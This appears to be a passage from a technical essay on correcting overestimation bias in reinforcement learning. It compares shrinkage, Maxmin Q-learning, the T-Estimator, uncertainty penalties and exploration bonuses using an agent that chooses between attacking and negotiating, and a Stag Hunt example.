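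An agent can also estimate the prior from its own data, for example by shrinking every estimate towards their average. With only two actions, shrinking never reverses their order, because the higher estimate stays above the average and the lower one stays below it. Berman and colleagues warn that the prior variance is hard to estimate reliably with few options, and that shrinkage can undervalue an option that really is far better. In their simulations, the uncorrected estimates led to the best choices. However, their main simulations gave each option the same number of tries and the same noise, so they don't test unequal tries or noise, where shrinkage should help most.

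Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. Their model for online experiments reduces this sensitivity by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor. In the 2026 version, the prior variance can differ between experiments, so the model can allow for unusually large effects, but it still needs a prior for how much those variances differ.

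### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, use N tables and give each action the lowest of its N estimates. The learner then takes the maximum over actions as usual, so its update target is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i} Q^i(s',a')$$

They calculate the bias for M equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −τ and τ:

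$$\gamma\tau\left[1-2\prod_{k=1}^{M}\frac{k}{k+1/N}\right]$$

With ten actions and no discounting, the bias is 0.82τ for one table, 0.46τ for two, 0.19τ for three and almost zero for four. With two actions, two tables already make it slightly negative. The right number of tables therefore depends on the number of actions, which can vary between situations.

This formula assumes that every action is equally noisy. When one is much noisier, taking the minimum lowers its estimate far more. If two tables share the data in the test case, the lower estimate for attacking is on average 2.0 below the true value, compared with 0.08 for negotiating. Lan and colleagues' learner also uses the lowest estimates when it acts, so their method, unlike double Q-learning, makes this agent less likely to attack. The chance of attacking falls from 21% to 9% when attacking is worth 2 less, and from 79% to 52%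 when it is worth 2 more.

Lan and colleagues tested whether overestimation is always harmful, using a version of Sutton and Barto's two-state example. Going right earned 0, while going left led to a region of noisy rewards that averaged slightly above 0 in one condition and slightly below 0 in the other. When the average was above 0, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, and double Q-learning settled on a worse one because it undervalued the noisy region. When the average was below 0, every method eventually learned to avoid that region, and double Q-learning did so fastest.

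Overestimation helps the agent discover when attacks lead to uncertain but good situations, but it also makes the agent fight unnecessarily when they lead to bad ones, until it learns that they are bad. The learners in this experiment could keep trying, so the overestimate slowed them down but caused no permanent mistake.

Waltz and Okhrin's T-Estimator adjusts the correction according to the evidence. It tests whether each action is significantly worse than the one with the highest estimate, drops those that are, and averages the remaining estimates. The significance level controls the bias. At 50% the method is the ordinary maximum, and lower levels usually keep more actions in the average.

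Suppose the agent's estimate for attacking is 3 higher than its estimate for negotiating. After four attacks, a difference must exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level, so the method averages the two estimates and values the situation at 1.5 above the estimate for negotiating. After 100 attacks, the threshold is about 0.8, so the method uses the higher estimate, 3 above negotiating.

The same rule can produce an underestimate. If the four attacks went badly and the estimate for attacking is 3 lower than for negotiating, the difference is again not significant. The situation's estimated value is then 1.5 below that of negotiating, even though the agent could negotiate. Earlier actions that lead to this situation look worse because of an attack the agent would not choose. The T-Estimator gives one value for the whole situation, so it doesn't determine which action the agent takes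 there.

### Penalties for uncertainty

An agent can also subtract a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty where it has less data:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Penalising uncertain estimates is a standard approach in fixed-data learning. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a learner able to collect more data benefits from inflating uncertain estimates, because it will then try those actions and learn their value. The same optimism leads a learner with fixed data to choose actions that the data barely cover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the guarantees for the penalised method depend only on how well the data cover the actions of the best policy. A shortage of attacks in the data therefore does little harm if the best policy is to negotiate, but if the best policy includes attacks, the agent may never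 find it.

Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, subtracts a multiple of each value estimate's standard deviation from the estimate and also restricts the learned policy to actions that the recorded behaviour supports. This restriction could exclude an attack that never appears in the record, however high its estimated value. Guo also notes that the penalised estimate is a valid lower bound on the true value only under certain statistical assumptions.

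Learners that can still act sometimes use penalties too. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) proves that subtracting a large enough multiple of the uncertainty in the learning targets prevents overestimation. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a random multiple of the predicted standard deviation of returns and gives uncertain results less weight in training. On six simulated movement tasks, the method's average score was about 40% higher than that of the algorithm it modifies.

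Gao and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can keep an agent from finding a better action it hasn't tried. Their numerical example doesn't show this, because the better action still ranks higher after the penalties. The tried action is worth 1 and the untried one 2, and their penalized estimates are 1.0 and 1.6. The order would reverse only if the untried action's penalty rose from 0.5 to more than 1.1.

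The effect of the penalty also depends on which kind of uncertainty it measures. A penalty based on estimator variance shrinks as the agent gains experience, but one based on the spread of returns may not, because some actions have erratic payoffs however often the agent tries them. The second kind can make the agent lastingly averse to risk, which goes well beyond correcting an overestimate. If the agent subtracted 0.7 standard deviations of payoff from each estimate, it would subtract 3.5 for attacking and 0.7 for negotiating. Even after 10,000 attacks, it would attack only if attacking was worth at least 2.8 more than negotiating.

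### Bonuses for rarely tried actions

Haupt and Narayanan propose the opposite adjustment. Since ε-greedy learners come to avoid risky actions after bad early results, they add a bonus to the estimate of any action the learner has seldom tried:

$$\hat q_a + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}$$

Here t is the number of rounds so far, Nₐ is how often the agent has tried action a, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. If ρ is large enough, the learner provably ends up choosing all the actions with the highest expected payoff equally often, however risky each one is. In a simulation with ρ at 0.02, the learner was still risk-averse because the bonus was too small to make up for bad early results.

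The bonus grows slowly while the agent avoids an action. Suppose an agent's first four attacks went badly, so it values attacking at 2 less than negotiating, although the two are equally good. If ρ is 2 and the agent only negotiates in the meantime, it will attack again at about round 220. Without a bonus or random exploration, it would never attack again. The bonus therefore corrects the hot stove effect, but by making rare attacks look better than they do in the data, which is the error at issue in the argument about conflict.

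### Which agents need a penalty and which need a bonus

The penalty and the bonus prevent different mistakes, so neither suits every agent. The next table compares them in the test case, assuming that attacking is worth 2 less than negotiating in 80% of situations and 2 more in the other 20%. Each adjustment is one standard error, which is the square root of the estimator variance. The table shows gains over 1,000 further rounds, compared with always negotiating.

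| How the agent compares the actions | Attacks when attacking is worse | Attacks when attacking is better | Average gain with a frozen policy | Average gain if it keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 21% | 79% | −20 | +280 |
| Lowest of two estimates | 9% | 52% | +70 | +200 |
| Penalty | 4% | 44% | +110 | +170 |
| Bonus | 56% | 96% | −520 | +300 |

The last column assumes that an agent that starts by attacking learns the true value after 96 more attacks and then chooses correctly. An agent that starts by negotiating never attacks again.

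An agent that keeps learning will attack by mistake for at most 96 rounds, but if it wrongly refuses to attack, it misses the benefit of attacking in all 1,000. The bonus therefore does best, even though attacking is usually worse. With a frozen policy, both mistakes last for all 1,000 rounds, and the penalty does best because mistaken attacks are more common.

Freezing the policy doesn't by itself justify a penalty. If attacking were better in half of all situations, a frozen agent would gain about 580 with plain averages and about 400 with either the penalty or the bonus. The penalty helps in the table because attacking is usually worse there, which plain averages don't account for. The best rule in that case is to attack only if the estimate for attacking is at least 2.2 higher, and the penalty happens to require a difference of 2.4. Shrinkage with an accurate prior would give the right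 threshold without relying on chance.

The case for a penalty is stronger when an attack is irreversible, because the agent can't use what it learns from a mistake and the bonus therefore serves no purpose. A penalty also guards against temporary errors. In the earlier example, where an agent has a 1% chance of attacking each day, a penalty of one standard deviation cuts the chance of an attack within 100 days from 63% to about 4%, if the daily errors are independent and normal.

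A developer could use an uncertainty bonus while the agent practises in a simulator, then switch to an uncertainty penalty when it faces real opponents. The practice would reduce the uncertainty and therefore the penalty. But if real opponents behave differently from simulated ones, the agent's value estimates can be badly wrong even where their variance is small, and a penalty based on that variance won't correct them.

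### Rarely tried cooperation

These formulas treat attacks and peaceful actions the same way. A penalty for uncertainty lowers the estimated value of any action the agent has rarely tried, and in some games that action is cooperation.

In the earlier Stag Hunt, if the partner hunts stag 90% of the time, hunting stag is worth 3.6 on average and hunting hare is always worth 3. An agent that has hunted stag five times values stag above hare if at least four of those hunts succeeded, which happens in 92% of training runs. If we subtract one standard error from each estimate, about 0.54 for stag and zero for hare, the stag estimate after four successes falls from 3.2 to 2.66, so the agent hunts hare. It then hunts stag only if all five hunts succeeded, which happens in 59% of runs.

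The penalty therefore raises the rate of mistaken defection from 8% to 41%. An agent that has mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma could have the same problem, since its few attempts at cooperation would carry the larger penalty. A developer who wants less conflict could apply the penalty only to attacks and other actions that are hard to undo, and give rarely tried cooperation a bonus where a failed attempt does little harm. But the developer would have to label the actions in advance, and in the Stag Hunt the defecting action is hunting hare, which harms the partner only if the partner was counting on help.
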